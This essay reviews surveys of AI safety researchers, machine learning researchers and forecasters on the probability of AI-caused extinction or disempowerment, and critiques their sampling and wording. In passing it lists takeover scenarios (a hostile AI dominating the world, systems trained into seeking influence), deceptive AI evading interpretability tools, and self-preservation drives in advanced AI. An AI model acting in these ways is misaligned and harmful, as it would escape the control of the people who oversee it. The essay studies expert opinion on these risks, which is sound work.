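Unlike a list of signatures, a survey can count people who disagree, provided that the right people answer and the question is clear. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders of work on existential risk, asked attendees, "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25 per cent. Most attendees took the danger very seriously but did not expect it to happen.

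### The answers from the 2026 summit

The organisers published the answers of the 59 people who gave permission. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote most of the accompanying report, and the organisers checked its claims by hand. With the 59 answers in a line from lowest to highest, the landmarks are:

| Place in the line | Answer |
|---|---|
| lowest | 5% |
| a quarter of the way up | 14% |
| middle (the median) | 25% |
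| three quarters of the way up | 50% |
| highest | 95% |

About three quarters of the respondents gave at least 14 per cent, and about a quarter gave 50 or more. The most common answers were in the twenties.

Between 15 and 25 per cent of the respondents thought that extinction or permanent disempowerment was more likely than not. Nine people gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, and no more than about 15 can have given one above 50 per cent, because the 75th percentile was 50.

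The mean was 34 per cent, well above the median, because a few high answers pulled it up. The nine highest answers came from 15 per cent of respondents but made up at least 31 per cent of the sum of all answers (9 × 70 out of 59 × 34.1). The median is the better guide to what a typical respondent thought.

Nobody answered below 5 per cent. Most people would probably treat a 5 per cent chance of losing everything this century as a high priority. The serious-risk claim therefore seems to have nearly unanimous support in this group, as one would expect at a meeting about existential risk.

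### What the summit question leaves open

The question didn't mention AI, so someone who answered 25 per cent might have attributed 20 points of that to AI, or only 10. One respondent thought full extinction fairly hard to bring about, and said that most of their probability came from later effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapsed. Even the nine people who answered 70 per cent or more might not all accept the claim that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe.

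It also merged extinction and permanent disempowerment, which respondents saw very differently. One respondent put extinction below 10 per cent but thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't call it disempowerment if carefully considered human preferences still had a major influence, even in a world without humans as they exist today. A third drew the line at deliberately handing over to a successor species that kept many human values. These respondents could therefore have imagined the same future and given it different probabilities.

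The near-certainty claim is harder to test, because the question wasn't conditional on anyone building superintelligence. The highest answer was 95 per cent, but a respondent who thought governments might prevent superintelligence from being built could have been more than 95 per cent sure that it would cause a catastrophe if it were built.

The answers still limit how many people could hold the claim, because a person's overall risk estimate can't be lower than the part that comes from superintelligence.

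At least half of the respondents put the chance of catastrophe before 2100 at 25 per cent or less. To be consistent, each of them must either reject the near-certainty claim or doubt that anyone will build superintelligence this way early enough to cause a catastrophe by then. For example, a respondent who accepts the claim might put the chance of catastrophe at 95 per cent if anyone builds it. If their overall answer is 25 per cent, they can put the chance that anyone builds it in time at no more than 0.25 ÷ 0.95, or about 26 per cent.

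The second option is hard to reconcile with their other answers. The organisers asked when AGI would have a 50 per cent chance of existing, and defined it as AI able to automate more than 90 per cent of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median answer was 2033 and the latest was 2045. A respondent could expect AGI by then and still expect a permanent halt before superintelligence, or quite different methods. But it seems unlikely that half of the group expected either, so the survey is fairly good indirect evidence that most of its respondents reject the near-certainty claim.

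Expectations about timing also explain little of the disagreement. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means that differences in expected timing account for roughly 6 per cent (0.25 squared) of the variation in those estimates.

In memos written for the meeting, some attendees thought that alignment could be solvable and that developers had substantially reduced the worrying signs in recent models. Others thought that today's models are already misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's existence if the models were more capable. They also disagreed about whether having AI systems do the alignment research is a real plan or little more than building a superintelligence and hoping for the best.

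### More effort against which danger?

The organisers also asked whether people working on existential risk should put more or less effort into various dangers, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). Takeover by misaligned AI, the danger at the centre of MIRI's case, averaged −0.14. This is a very slight lean towards less effort, the same as if eight people had answered "less" and the other 51 had asked for no change. The lean came almost entirely from respondents who didn't expect AGI until after 2032, while those who expected it sooner leaned towards more effort.

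Respondents much more strongly supported work on human takeovers, in which people use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Support for this work averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more of it. When respondents chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources, advocacy and policy ranked highest. Only 15 per cent chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth of 14.

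The slight lean against misaligned takeover doesn't show that respondents had stopped worrying about it. They could consider it the greatest danger and still oppose giving it more resources if they thought it already had enough. The wording was also unclear. One critic guessed that some respondents assumed the total budget would grow and could vote for more of everything, while others assumed a fixed budget and had to vote for less of something. If the budget was fixed, the lean might mean only that respondents wanted a bigger share for something else.

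These answers give little evidence of how likely anyone thought an AI takeover was, but they show that a leading safety researcher's worries can extend well beyond it. There was broad agreement in the memos that the dangers of AI that obeys its owners, such as extreme concentration of power, could matter as much as alignment. Someone with that outlook might give a high p(doom) while expecting AI to do exactly as its owners say.

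### The guest list

The critic who guessed that the summit's network does about 30 per cent of the field's thinking also said that the survey's organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas. He said the organisers told them to read memos by some of the most prominent people who held those ideas, then polled them and presented the results as agreement among the field's leaders. Several widely read memos had argued for more attention to human takeovers, which then came top of the poll.

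The organisers accepted that the group was selected for its outlook, which they thought fair for an event about existential risk, but they disputed that the reading had influenced the survey answers. They had recommended certain memos at first, but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and some of the recommended memos ranked below others. Many people had probably answered the survey before they read the memos or saw the full agenda. The organisers had the impression that attendees held a wide range of views.

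This reply is reasonably convincing about the memos, though they bear more on spending than on the probability of catastrophe. It doesn't resolve the problem of who was absent. A reader named five schools of thought in the field, including MIRI's and the pause campaign's, and an attendee judged that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. The organisers also acknowledged that publishing only the answers of people who consented adds another bias.

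Missing MIRI supporters would have raised the median, but it would take about 30 of them to raise it to 50 per cent. When the 59 answers are ranked from lowest to highest, the median is the 30th, and the answers reach 50 per cent at about the 45th. Adding 30 people who all answered 95 per cent, about half the size of the published sample, would make the 45th answer the median. Missing academics might have lowered the median.

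Another objection was that so large a gathering averages together the views of real leaders and people with much less influence. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the summit, had made a similar point about an earlier one. According to CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, the event brought together people who work on the problems directly and people who support them so that they could make connections, and wasn't an attempt to gather the people doing the most valuable work. If the 2026 event followed the same policy, some respondents were probably organisers or funders who don't do research.

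### The 2021 survey of safety organisations

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent a two-question survey to about 117 people at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for Human-Compatible AI and the funder Open Philanthropy, along with some who had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied, or about 38 per cent.

Both questions asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been. In the first, the cause was humanity doing too little technical safety research. For comparison, Bensinger suggested imagining ten thousand top researchers who could work on the problem for 200 years before AGI arrived. The median answer was 20 per cent. In the second, the cause was AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was 30 per cent.

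Bensinger published each person's answers without names, so readers can count how many were above 50 per cent. One person gave only ranges. Of the other 43, nine (21 per cent) answered above 50 per cent on the first question and 13 (30 per cent) on the second. Another five answered exactly 50 per cent on the second question, and nine answered 10 per cent or less.

Respondents from different organisations gave strikingly different answers to the second question:

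| Stated employer | Respondents | Lowest answer | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 66% | 98% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 2% | 30% |

The two groups' estimates don't overlap. The samples are tiny, at five and six people, and 17 respondents stated no employer, but the view that catastrophe is likely could easily have been normal at one organisation and rare at the other. Without the five respondents from MIRI, eight of the remaining 38, or 21 per cent, gave estimates above one half.

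In 2017 Bensinger, a researcher at the most pessimistic organisation surveyed, wrote that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind and the two university groups would assign a probability above 10 per cent to roughly the outcome in the first question of his later survey. Only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents did, or 58 per cent. He thought that opinion had probably shifted since 2017, but he also said the result cast some doubt on his original claim.

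The wording mattered a great deal here as well. One respondent answered 20 per cent to the first question and 90 per cent to the second, because technical research seemed to them necessary but far from sufficient. Another answered 50 per cent to the second question but said their answer would be about 15 per cent on the most plausible narrow reading. A broad reading could include a future in which nobody ever builds advanced AI, because the AI that exists isn't good enough to do what people want.

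A respondent from OpenAI gave about 2 per cent to both questions and put the chance that humans achieve AGI at about 94 per cent. Doubt that AGI will arrive therefore can't explain the low estimates, so this person almost certainly rejected the near-certainty claim. They also wrote that they took these probabilities "quite seriously", which amounts to the serious-risk claim, though most people would call 2 per cent small. Five other respondents gave 90 per cent or more to the second question. Two worked at MIRI, and the other three didn't state an employer.

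Non-response bias could have changed these results substantially. Seventy-three of the people Bensinger contacted didn't answer, and 13 of those who did gave a figure above 50 per cent. The share of everyone he contacted who would have gone above 50 per cent could therefore be anywhere from 11 per cent, if no non-respondents would have, to 74 per cent, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is realistic, but the range shows how little a 38 per cent response rate can establish by itself. Bensinger checked whether MIRI staff had answered more readily than others and found only a small difference. They were about 15 per cent of the people he asked and 19 per cent of the respondents who named an employer.

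He also warned that people might have given higher answers to please him, because they knew he thought the risk was high. One reader compared the results with about 15 earlier estimates, most of them public, and found that the survey's answers were roughly the fourth highest. Another reader suggested that people give lower numbers in public to avoid seeming weird, and admitted having done so in two conversations about when powerful AI would arrive. This slightly supports Yudkowsky's remark in TIME that researchers admit more in private. But the comparison is rough, because the earlier estimates covered different outcomes and periods. Even the survey's answers, which were less public, had medians of 20 and 30 per cent.

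Estimates were much higher in a survey inside a single organisation. *Conjecture internal survey* (Sala, 2023) reports the answers of 23 employees of Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, in April 2023. Their median estimate was a 70 per cent chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Including deliberate misuse raised the median to 80 per cent. Nobody answered below 10 per cent, and most answered above 60 per cent.

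A majority at Conjecture therefore thought catastrophe likely, and their estimates didn't include outside causes or mild forms of disempowerment. Only three people put the broader risk above 90 per cent. The question set no time limit, though Sala suspected that most people were thinking of roughly this century. Conjecture's median comes from 23 people who all chose to work at the same firm, so it can't be assumed to represent AI safety researchers in general.

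### How a catastrophe would happen

One survey is especially easy to misread, because its percentages look like estimates of the risk. Alexis Carlier, Sam Clarke and Jonas Schuett carried it out in August 2020 and published results in 2021. They contacted 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 responded, a much better rate than Bensinger's. They asked respondents to *assume* that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then to say how likely it was that each of five scenarios had been the cause:

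- a single AI system hostile to humanity's interests rapidly becomes able to dominate the world;
- several AI systems that training has accidentally taught to seek influence cause a catastrophe once they are capable enough;
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure in place of the ones people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence;
- developments in AI lead to a catastrophic war between humans;
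- somebody deliberately misuses AI.

The median for each of the five was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, with 20 per cent for "other scenarios". These numbers are conditional on a catastrophe occurring, so none of them is a p(doom). A researcher who puts the total risk at 2 per cent and one who puts it at 80 per cent might both answer "10 per cent" for the first scenario. That answer implies a 0.2 per cent chance of the scenario happening for the first researcher and an 8 per cent chance for the second, but the survey provides no way to distinguish them. Adding the six medians gives a total between 70 and 82.5 per cent, which looks alarming but is meaningless.

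The survey found disagreement about the cause. For every scenario, at least one respondent thought it at least 70 per cent likely to be the cause, but 96 per cent of respondents gave at least one scenario 10 per cent or less. Their median confidence was low, at 2 on a scale from 0 (choosing at random) to 6 (as sure as about the odds of a fair die).

The first scenario is the field's original account of how machines would escape human control, which Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made famous. By 2020 the middle half of respondents gave it a probability of between 5 and 20 per cent, and 69 per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate since their first year in the field. They may have come to doubt the scenario, or they may only have learned of others that seemed likely to happen sooner. The median respondent still gave half of the probability to the three scenarios in which AI systems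 themselves go wrong, so loss of human control remained the largest single worry.

*Big Picture AI Safety* found a similar spread of views in 17 interviews conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. Asked how AI might cause an existential catastrophe, interviewees most often described takeover by a misaligned AI. Seven accepted this story to some degree, and two explicitly rejected it. The other eight can't be counted either way, because the interviews were loosely structured and didn't always cover the question. The interviewer had expected less opposition to the standard view and concluded that the field is more divided on important questions than outsiders might think.

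Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected the story, said that, contrary to older arguments about AI, language models don't take requests too literally. A user can ask for something in a few words and usually get what they had in mind. He thought an AI might take over, but only if a person told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at around 1 per cent. She was more worried about extreme inequality becoming permanent, which she put at around 5 per cent. Gillian Hadfield feared that banks and courts would come to depend on AI systems that nobody could trust to follow social and legal rules, and that the economy would collapse along with people's trust in its institutions.

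Four interviewees doubted that any simple story could describe what would happen. Many also disliked being asked for a probability of disaster, and some said that a precise figure wouldn't help anyone prevent it. The interviewer chose people partly for their variety of opinion, but everyone approached was at least partly persuaded that AI could be an existential risk. They included several members of MIRI, none of whom was available. Because of this selection, the interviews are useful for learning which views exist but not for estimating how common each one is.

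### Pessimism about alignment

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers about 125 alignment researchers, almost all recruited through a post on LessWrong, with a $40 donation to charity offered for each eligible response. On a five-point agreement scale, respondents generally disagreed that alignment research was on track to solve the problem before AGI, and over 60 per cent supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. A researcher can think that alignment work is going badly without expecting a catastrophe.

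The survey had no question about the probability of a catastrophe, and people with very different forecasts could answer "disagree" on this scale. One might believe that unaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, while another might expect governments to allow more time, or think that monitoring could keep AI systems under adequate control even if nobody ever solved alignment. Support for a pause doesn't show how likely someone thinks a catastrophe is either.

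Respondents were more hopeful than these results suggest. They leaned towards expecting significant progress on alignment before AGI arrives, or at least weren't pessimistic about it. They could expect this and still think the field isn't on track, since significant progress can fall short of a solution.

They were also asked to guess what the community as a whole believed, and they expected it to be more pessimistic than it was. Most didn't expect AGI within five years, but they wrongly thought that most of their colleagues did. These results and Bensinger's failed prediction, from two surveys three years apart, suggest that people in the field overestimate how pessimistic their colleagues are, so an insider's impression of a consensus on doom deserves some caution.

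Most respondents were under 30, and only about 40 per cent had been involved in the field for two years or more, though 18 per cent said they led or helped to lead an organisation. MIRI isn't among the employers that respondents named. AE Studio, the company that ran the survey, looks for neglected approaches to alignment, so it has an interest in the finding that existing approaches are insufficient. However, it published the anonymised data and a tool for analysing them, so others can check the results.

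More recent polls have asked about narrower controversies. In *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh (2026) invited forum readers to react to statements such as that most current evidence of misalignment comes from models playing a role. All three work for Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. A panel of 14 researchers had already responded privately to nearly all the same statements.

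The result closest to the question of catastrophe concerned whether deceptive AI systems will be able to hide from the tools researchers use to examine a model's inner workings. Of the forum voters, 84 per cent agreed that they will. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reports that the panel was almost evenly divided, with an average of +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. One panellist expected an arms race between the systems and the tools, while another thought the tools would keep working with reasonable precautions.

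This disagreement is about one safeguard, and people on either side could accept or reject the claim that catastrophe is likely. The panel is also an unusual sample, because most of its members focus on "s-risks", the possibility that AI will lead to suffering on an astronomical scale. A reader pointed out that about five of the 14 seemed to work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and that nobody would say close to half of core alignment researchers do. CaML accepted the criticism.

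Another reader didn't know how to answer because his responses could range from strong agreement to strong disagreement depending on the definitions. Brazilek and colleagues had added footnotes to clarify some terms, but people still interpreted words such as "suffering" and "neglected" differently. The scale was also flawed because a voter who chose the middle might have thought carefully and found the arguments balanced, or might have had no idea.

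### The surveys compared

None of these surveys drew a random sample from a list of everyone in the field, and Field's survey of AI experts included too few safety specialists to make up for it. None included a question about how likely it is that everyone would die if someone built a superintelligence with present methods. The closest question to the indifference claim is Bensinger's second, about systems that don't do what the people deploying them intended. That is still a different question, since a machine could disobey its owners and still care about people.

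| Group and number of respondents | Date | Question | Result | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| summit attendees, 59 | February 2026 | chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | median 25%; 15–25% of people above one half | serious-risk and likely-catastrophe, both roughly; near-certainty only indirectly |
| staff of safety organisations and others, 44 (Bensinger) | May 2021 | chance of a drastically worse future because AI doesn't do what its deployers intend | median 30%; 13 of 43 people above one half | likely-catastrophe, roughly |
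| employees of Conjecture, 23 (Sala) | April 2023 | chance of extinction or similar disempowerment because humans can't control AI | median 70% | likely-catastrophe, at one company |
| safety and governance researchers, 75 (Carlier, Clarke and Schuett) | August 2020 | which scenario was the cause, assuming a catastrophe | medians of 10–12.5% for each of five scenarios | none, because it assumes the catastrophe |
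| safety researchers in interviews, 17 (*Big Picture AI Safety*) | March 2023 to February 2024 | how AI could cause an existential catastrophe | 7 accepted the takeover story to some degree, 2 rejected it | none directly |
| alignment researchers, about 125 (Berg and colleagues) | 2024 | agreement that alignment is on track, and with a pause or slowdown | mostly not on track; over 60% for a pause or slowdown | none directly |
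| research panel, 14 (CaML) | 2026 | agreement that deceptive AI will evade tools that examine its workings | almost evenly divided | none directly |

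## How AI researchers at large and forecasters compare

In most surveys of AI safety researchers, the median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe has been between 20 and 30 per cent. Machine learning researchers as a whole give lower figures, usually 5 or 10 per cent, and superforecasters have given far lower ones. The ranking is fairly reliable, but the size of the differences is much less so, because hardly any two surveys have covered the same event, and some of the people who run them think the others ask the wrong question.

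### New surveys from 2026

More than half of the AI researchers in a survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 want to slow or stop the development of frontier AI (the most capable systems). Two years earlier, over 60 per cent of alignment researchers had backed a pause or a dramatic slowdown. The questions were worded differently, and "slowing" can mean very little, but going by these results, AI researchers at large may be closer to safety specialists on policy than on the odds of disaster. As with other polls on a pause, this majority doesn't count as support for any of the four claims about catastrophe.

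National security professionals answered a similar question in a survey published that September. Most respondents in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to pursue global AI leadership. That result depends on their tolerance as much as on their forecast, so the majority would include someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent but would tolerate only 0.5 per cent, and exclude someone who puts it at 20 per cent but would tolerate 30 per cent. The Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition on superintelligence, supported the survey.

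For probabilities, the best recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute surveys again and again, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. Forecasters estimated the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They did so for two imagined worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives these medians for the experts:

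| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The 10 per cent in the last row differs from a p(doom) because it includes disasters from which humanity would recover and leaves out a takeover that killed nobody. It also covers much more than AI takeover. Some panellists wrote that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it, and they might attribute a nuclear war or an engineered plague to AI. The median expert attributed about two thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI in the rapid world, and roughly 30 per cent in the slow one.

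By the same reasoning as for the summit survey, at least half of the panel probably rejects the near-certainty claim. An expert who accepted the claim and still answered 10 per cent would have to think there is only about an 11 per cent chance that anyone will build superintelligence with present methods this century, even if AI matches the best humans by 2030, which few people would find believable.

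The same experts gave a median probability of 62 per cent to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050, most often through errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks. Superforecasters put it at 70 per cent and the public at 35 per cent. Some panellists expected disasters of this size to frighten governments into passing protective laws before anything worse could happen, which is one reason a person might expect serious harm but still put the chance of catastrophe at a few per cent.

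### The AI Impacts surveys

The most quoted figures for AI researchers at large come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that has surveyed authors of machine learning papers since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, describe the results. Each respondent received one of three questions, at random, about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment":

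| Cause | Time limit | Median |
|---|---|---|
| future AI advances | none | 5% |
| human inability to control future advanced AI | none | 10% |
| future AI advances | 100 years | 5% |

A separate question about "extremely bad" long-run outcomes, with extinction as the example, also had a median answer of 5 per cent. Depending on the question, 38 to 51 per cent of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10 per cent chance.

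About half or more of the respondents put the risk below 10 per cent, so AI researchers are far from a consensus that catastrophe is likely. They also have no consensus that the danger is negligible. Of all respondents, 68 per cent thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, yet 48 per cent of these optimists gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59 per cent gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely good outcome.

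Doubt about superintelligence doesn't seem to explain the low figures. In the survey, "high-level machine intelligence" meant unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance that this would be feasible by 2047, and the median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years after that. Someone who held both beliefs and also thought superintelligence would almost certainly cause extinction ought to put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, but the usual answer was 5 or 10 per cent.

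Researchers' expectations about speed have changed much more than their estimates of the danger. Between the 2022 and 2023 AI Impacts surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance moved from 2060 to 2047. Their median estimate of the chance of extremely bad outcomes was 5 per cent in 2016, 2022 and 2023. LEAP's experts, by contrast, said that rapid progress would make catastrophe about five times as likely as slow progress would. The AI Impacts respondents may have been choosing a familiar small number each time.

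These answers are now three years old, and even the shortened timelines look too long. In 2023 the combined forecast still put the solution of a Millennium Prize problem, one of a few famous open questions in mathematics, more than ten years away. The proof of one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, was made with AI and appeared in November 2026. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but the results had not appeared by March 2026. The published surveys therefore can't show whether the events of 2025 and 2026 have made AI researchers more worried.

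### Who answers, and what the answers are worth

Only 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 took part. If worried researchers were even somewhat more likely to reply, the medians would overstate the profession's concern. Half of the respondents gave estimates of 5 per cent or more. If people with such views were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, they would be half of the sample but only a third of the profession, and the true median would be below 5 per cent.

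Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered this and other objections in October 2025 in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and most respondents could earn $50 for taking part. Of those who answered at least one question, 95 per cent reached the end, so few people can have quit because extinction came up. Even if those who left had been the least worried, the medians would still have been 5 per cent. In 2022 Grace had also tried sending the invitation under different names, including Oxford's and MIRI's, and under no name. She saw no systematic difference in who replied, though she admits that this wasn't a careful experiment.

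Her best evidence comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. The survey asked how much thought people had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", which meant at most that it had come up in conversation a few times, the median risk was again 5 per cent. People who have thought so little about superintelligence are unlikely to have taken a 15-minute survey in order to spread alarm about it. Only about 10 per cent of respondents called the topic a particular interest, so safety researchers probably made up no more than roughly that share of the sample.

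This is a good defence against the charge that activists dominated the survey. But if people who have hardly considered the question give the same answer as everyone else, the answer may not owe much to expertise. Some of them presumably made up a number on the spot. The 5 per cent is therefore decent evidence that most machine learning researchers don't rule out disaster when asked, but rather poor evidence of how large the danger is. Grace largely agrees, seeing "little reason" to think the forecasts highly reliable. She defends them mainly as a correction to the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

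Non-response can also skew the results in the other direction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected that some made respondents assume that somebody will eventually build high-level machine intelligence. The results leave out researchers who decline for the same reasons. AI Impacts later invited people who turned down the 2024 survey to explain why. Twelve did, and two of them cited effects they expected such research to have, such as drawing attention to long-term risks at the expense of present ones. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common that motive is.

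None of the three questions in the table contains the assumption Dietterich complains about, though his complaint is fair for questions that do. Respondents give the probability that advances in AI, or a failure to control AI, will lead to extinction or something close to it, so those who think human-level AI is impossible can answer zero.

### What wording does to a number

In the table, the median for extinction from losing control of advanced AI was twice the median for extinction from AI in general, even though the first is one form of the second and so can't be more likely. Different people answered each version of the question, but the groups were random and large, so the most likely explanation is that the phrase "human inability to control" brings a vivid story to mind, which makes the outcome seem more probable. Adding a limit of 100 years should also have lowered the estimates,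 since it excludes everything later, but that median stayed at 5%.

The survey's questions about timing show even larger effects. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when they would be able to do so in every *occupation*. The even-odds date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, although the two achievements sound nearly the same. The form of the question also mattered. Researchers who named the year by which high-level machine intelligence would have a 50 per cent chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while the answers of those who gave probabilities for set years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues deliberately used several framings to expose such inconsistencies. A difference of a few percentage points between two surveys can therefore come from the wording alone.

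Estimates of small probabilities can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In an experiment reported in 2023, Karger and colleagues gave some people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then asked them to state the risk of extinction as "1 in X". These people's estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Perhaps, then, many researchers who write "5%" mean only "unlikely". AI Impacts replies that anyone who means one in a million could enter 0 or 1 per cent, and that many respondents gave 10 per cent or more, which is hard to interpret as almost zero. Grace also points out that the effect has been found only once. The experiment would be worth repeating with AI researchers, since a change of format that lowered the headline figure even a hundredfold would matter more than any other question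 of method in this debate.

Even a sound survey can be summarised wrongly. LEAP's panellists estimated what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that the world most resembled the rapid scenario, and the average prediction was 23 per cent. The report on the results at first presented this as the probability of that scenario. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected the wording after a critic, titotal, pointed out the error. The two quantities can be very different. A panellist who was certain that 23 per cent of her colleagues would choose "rapid", and the rest something slower, might think the rapid world had no chance of arriving. Weighting the rapid world's 10 per cent risk by 0.23 to get an overall risk estimate from LEAP would therefore give a meaningless result.

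Grace also concedes that nobody knows what outcomes her respondents were imagining. The questions group extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and some of the written comments were about other disasters. She suspects that literal extinction makes up a small part of the total probability. Headlines that report the median as a "5 per cent chance of extinction" therefore overstate what the researchers believe, perhaps by a lot.

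### Asking about worries

Some social scientists think researchers shouldn't be asked for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that such questions treat respondents as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hide how varied and uncertain their opinions are. Their survey, from June and July 2024, included the open question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" A researcher sorted the 3,718 written answers into categories.

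No single worry dominated the answers. The most common were malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and the effect on jobs (7.1). About 126 people (3.4 per cent) named existential risk, well below the 5.1 per cent who named hype. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal" technology whose dangers come from the people who use it. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, an article by the same team, answers the question in its title with "Our survey suggests not".

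That answer goes too far because the categories split up related fears. The researchers counted "alignment and control" (4.0 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1.0) separately from existential risk. One disempowerment answer predicted the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which would be an existential catastrophe by the usual definition. If no answer fell into two of these categories, the three together come to 8.4 per cent. That is an upper limit, since many of the alignment answers may concern lesser harms, but it would be close to the share for misinformation.

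More importantly, a person has only one greatest worry. Suppose a researcher thinks AI is 90 per cent likely to flood elections with misinformation and 5 per cent likely to end humanity. Her probability of extinction matches the AI Impacts median, but she may well name misinformation as her greatest worry because it is nearly certain and has already begun. If every AI researcher were like her, one survey would accurately report a median 5 per cent chance of extinction, while the other would accurately report that nobody named extinction as their greatest worry.

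The questions also differ in how much they prompt respondents. AI Impacts asks about extinction directly, so even someone who has never considered it has to give a number. An open question records only what comes to mind unprompted, and tends to favour whatever was in the news or whatever the respondent was working on that week. Neither is a neutral way to find out what people believe. Both are relevant to the serious-risk claim, which is that a catastrophe is probable enough and that it deserves high priority. A median of 5 per cent supports the first half. The rarity of existential risk among the written answers casts some doubt on whether most researchers accept the second, though a danger can deserve high priority without being anybody's main worry.

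Grace and O'Donovan have each criticised the other's sample. O'Donovan and colleagues note that an organisation focused on existential risk ran Grace's AI Impacts survey. Grace replies that their survey had a response rate of 4 per cent, against 15 per cent for hers. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 per cent, which counts everyone who started the survey. They invited 99,516 people who had written AI papers, of whom 7,595 started the survey and 5,318 finished it. After dropping those who hadn't ticked the consent form, they kept 4,260, or 4.3 per cent of those invited. Grace's figure is better for judging how much non-response bias there could be. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who answer surveys like theirs are unlikely to be perfectly typical, and they offered no payment that might have attracted people with little interest in the subject.

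The two surveys agree fairly well on the larger picture. In O'Donovan's, 87 per cent of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh its risks or balance them, and 9 per cent thought the risks greater. About half of the sample considered AGI inevitable. Of these, 5 per cent named existential risk or alignment as their chief worry, compared with 1 per cent of the others, who were far more likely to name hype. Another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues discuss, by Bao, Calice and Brossard, grouped 2,352 AI scientists by their attitudes. The largest group, at 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits.

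### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

Many safety researchers have a simple explanation for why the wider profession is calmer than they are, which is that most machine learning researchers have never studied the arguments. Field designed his survey partly to test this. He recruited mostly from authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and added about 100 doctoral students, some 20 of his own contacts, and people from the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which supplied most of the safety researchers. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These five averages show where the groups differ:

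| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

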